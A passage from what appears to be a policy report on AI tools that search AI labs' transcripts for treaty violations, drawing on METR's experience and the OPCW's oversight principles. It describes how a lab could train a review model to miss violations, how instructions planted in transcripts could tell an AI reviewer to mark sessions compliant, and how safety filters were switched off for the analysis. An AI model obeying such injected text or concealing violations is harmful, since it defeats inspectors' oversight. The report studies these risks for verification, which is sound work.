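|---|---|---|
| The lab | Knows the lab's software and terms; no foreign program touches the records | The lab could train it to miss violations, and could see the inspectors' questions |
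| The inspectors | The lab cannot prepare it in advance | It could collect secrets or exaggerate violations; it may be weaker and unfamiliar with the lab's systems |
| Both, with two tools on the same records | Each side can check the other's results | More work, and the two tools may make the same mistakes |

METR's team used OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This had practical benefits, since the model ran on OpenAI's systems and OpenAI raised the team's usage limits tenfold. But the transcripts were full of hacking, so the model's safety filters initially obstructed the analysis, and the team could do its work only because OpenAI switched the filters off. In a treaty inspection, a lab that supplied the tool could slow the inspectors down just by leaving such filters on.

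Outside testing of the model would offer limited reassurance. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a version without the usual restrictions. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. An inspectorate that relied on a lab's model would need to test it and be free to report the results without the lab's permission.

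If the inspectors brought their own model, the lab would want to run it on a computer with no outside connection and strictly limit what it could report. The inspectors' government might not want to expose its best model to a foreign lab. A model with public weights would avoid that problem, and both sides could test it in advance. However, nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour.

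Using two tools seems safest. If each had the error rates in the example and they made their mistakes independently, the results would depend on how inspectors combined them:

- Transcripts that both tools flagged would include 81 violations and about 100 false alarms, which would take 15 hours to check.
- Transcripts that at least one tool flagged would include 99 violations and about 19,900 false alarms, which would take about 1,670 hours.

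Inspectors could read everything in the first group and a sample of the rest. They should look especially closely at transcripts that only their own tool flagged, since many real violations among them would suggest that the lab had tampered with its tool. But two models with similar training are likely to share weaknesses, such as a tendency to accept claims too readily, so the real benefit would be smaller than these figures suggest.

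Both tools are vulnerable to prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the records they read. For example, the lab or an agent could insert an instruction into a transcript for any AI reviewer to mark the session as compliant. Inspectors could plant such instructions in their mock transcripts to see whether the tool follows them.

### Human oversight at the OPCW

The OPCW, the inspectorate for chemical weapons, is already considering how far to trust AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its working group of 15 experts from 14 countries recommends an AI system to digitise, translate and organise declarations, in which states list their chemical activities. The group also suggests that AI could look for inconsistencies in the declarations.

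Under the group's first principle, experts keep final authority and AI assists but does not replace them. A qualified person would check each record against the original declaration before approving it, and would make any decision about what it means for compliance. The group draws on IAEA practice, which allows no automated decisions on matters significant for verification.

Several of the group's other proposals would suit a search of lab records:

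- The system keeps every original document unchanged and logs each later step, so that reviewers can tell whether a person or the AI made an error.
- The inspectorate tests the system on material with known answers and sets an error rate that triggers a full review.
- It begins with a small pilot under close supervision.
- It tells member states how it uses AI and what safeguards apply.
- It trains staff to recognise typical AI errors and not to rely too heavily on the output.

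The OPCW would use AI on declarations at its headquarters, where staff can take weeks over a difficult case, but inspectors on a challenge inspection of a lab might have only 84 hours. METR's investigators spot-checked their AI agents' work as far as they could, but admit they still had to defer to the agents substantially. An AI agreement should therefore limit how many flags each inspector may rule on in a day, and require the inspection report to state how many flags nobody had time to read.
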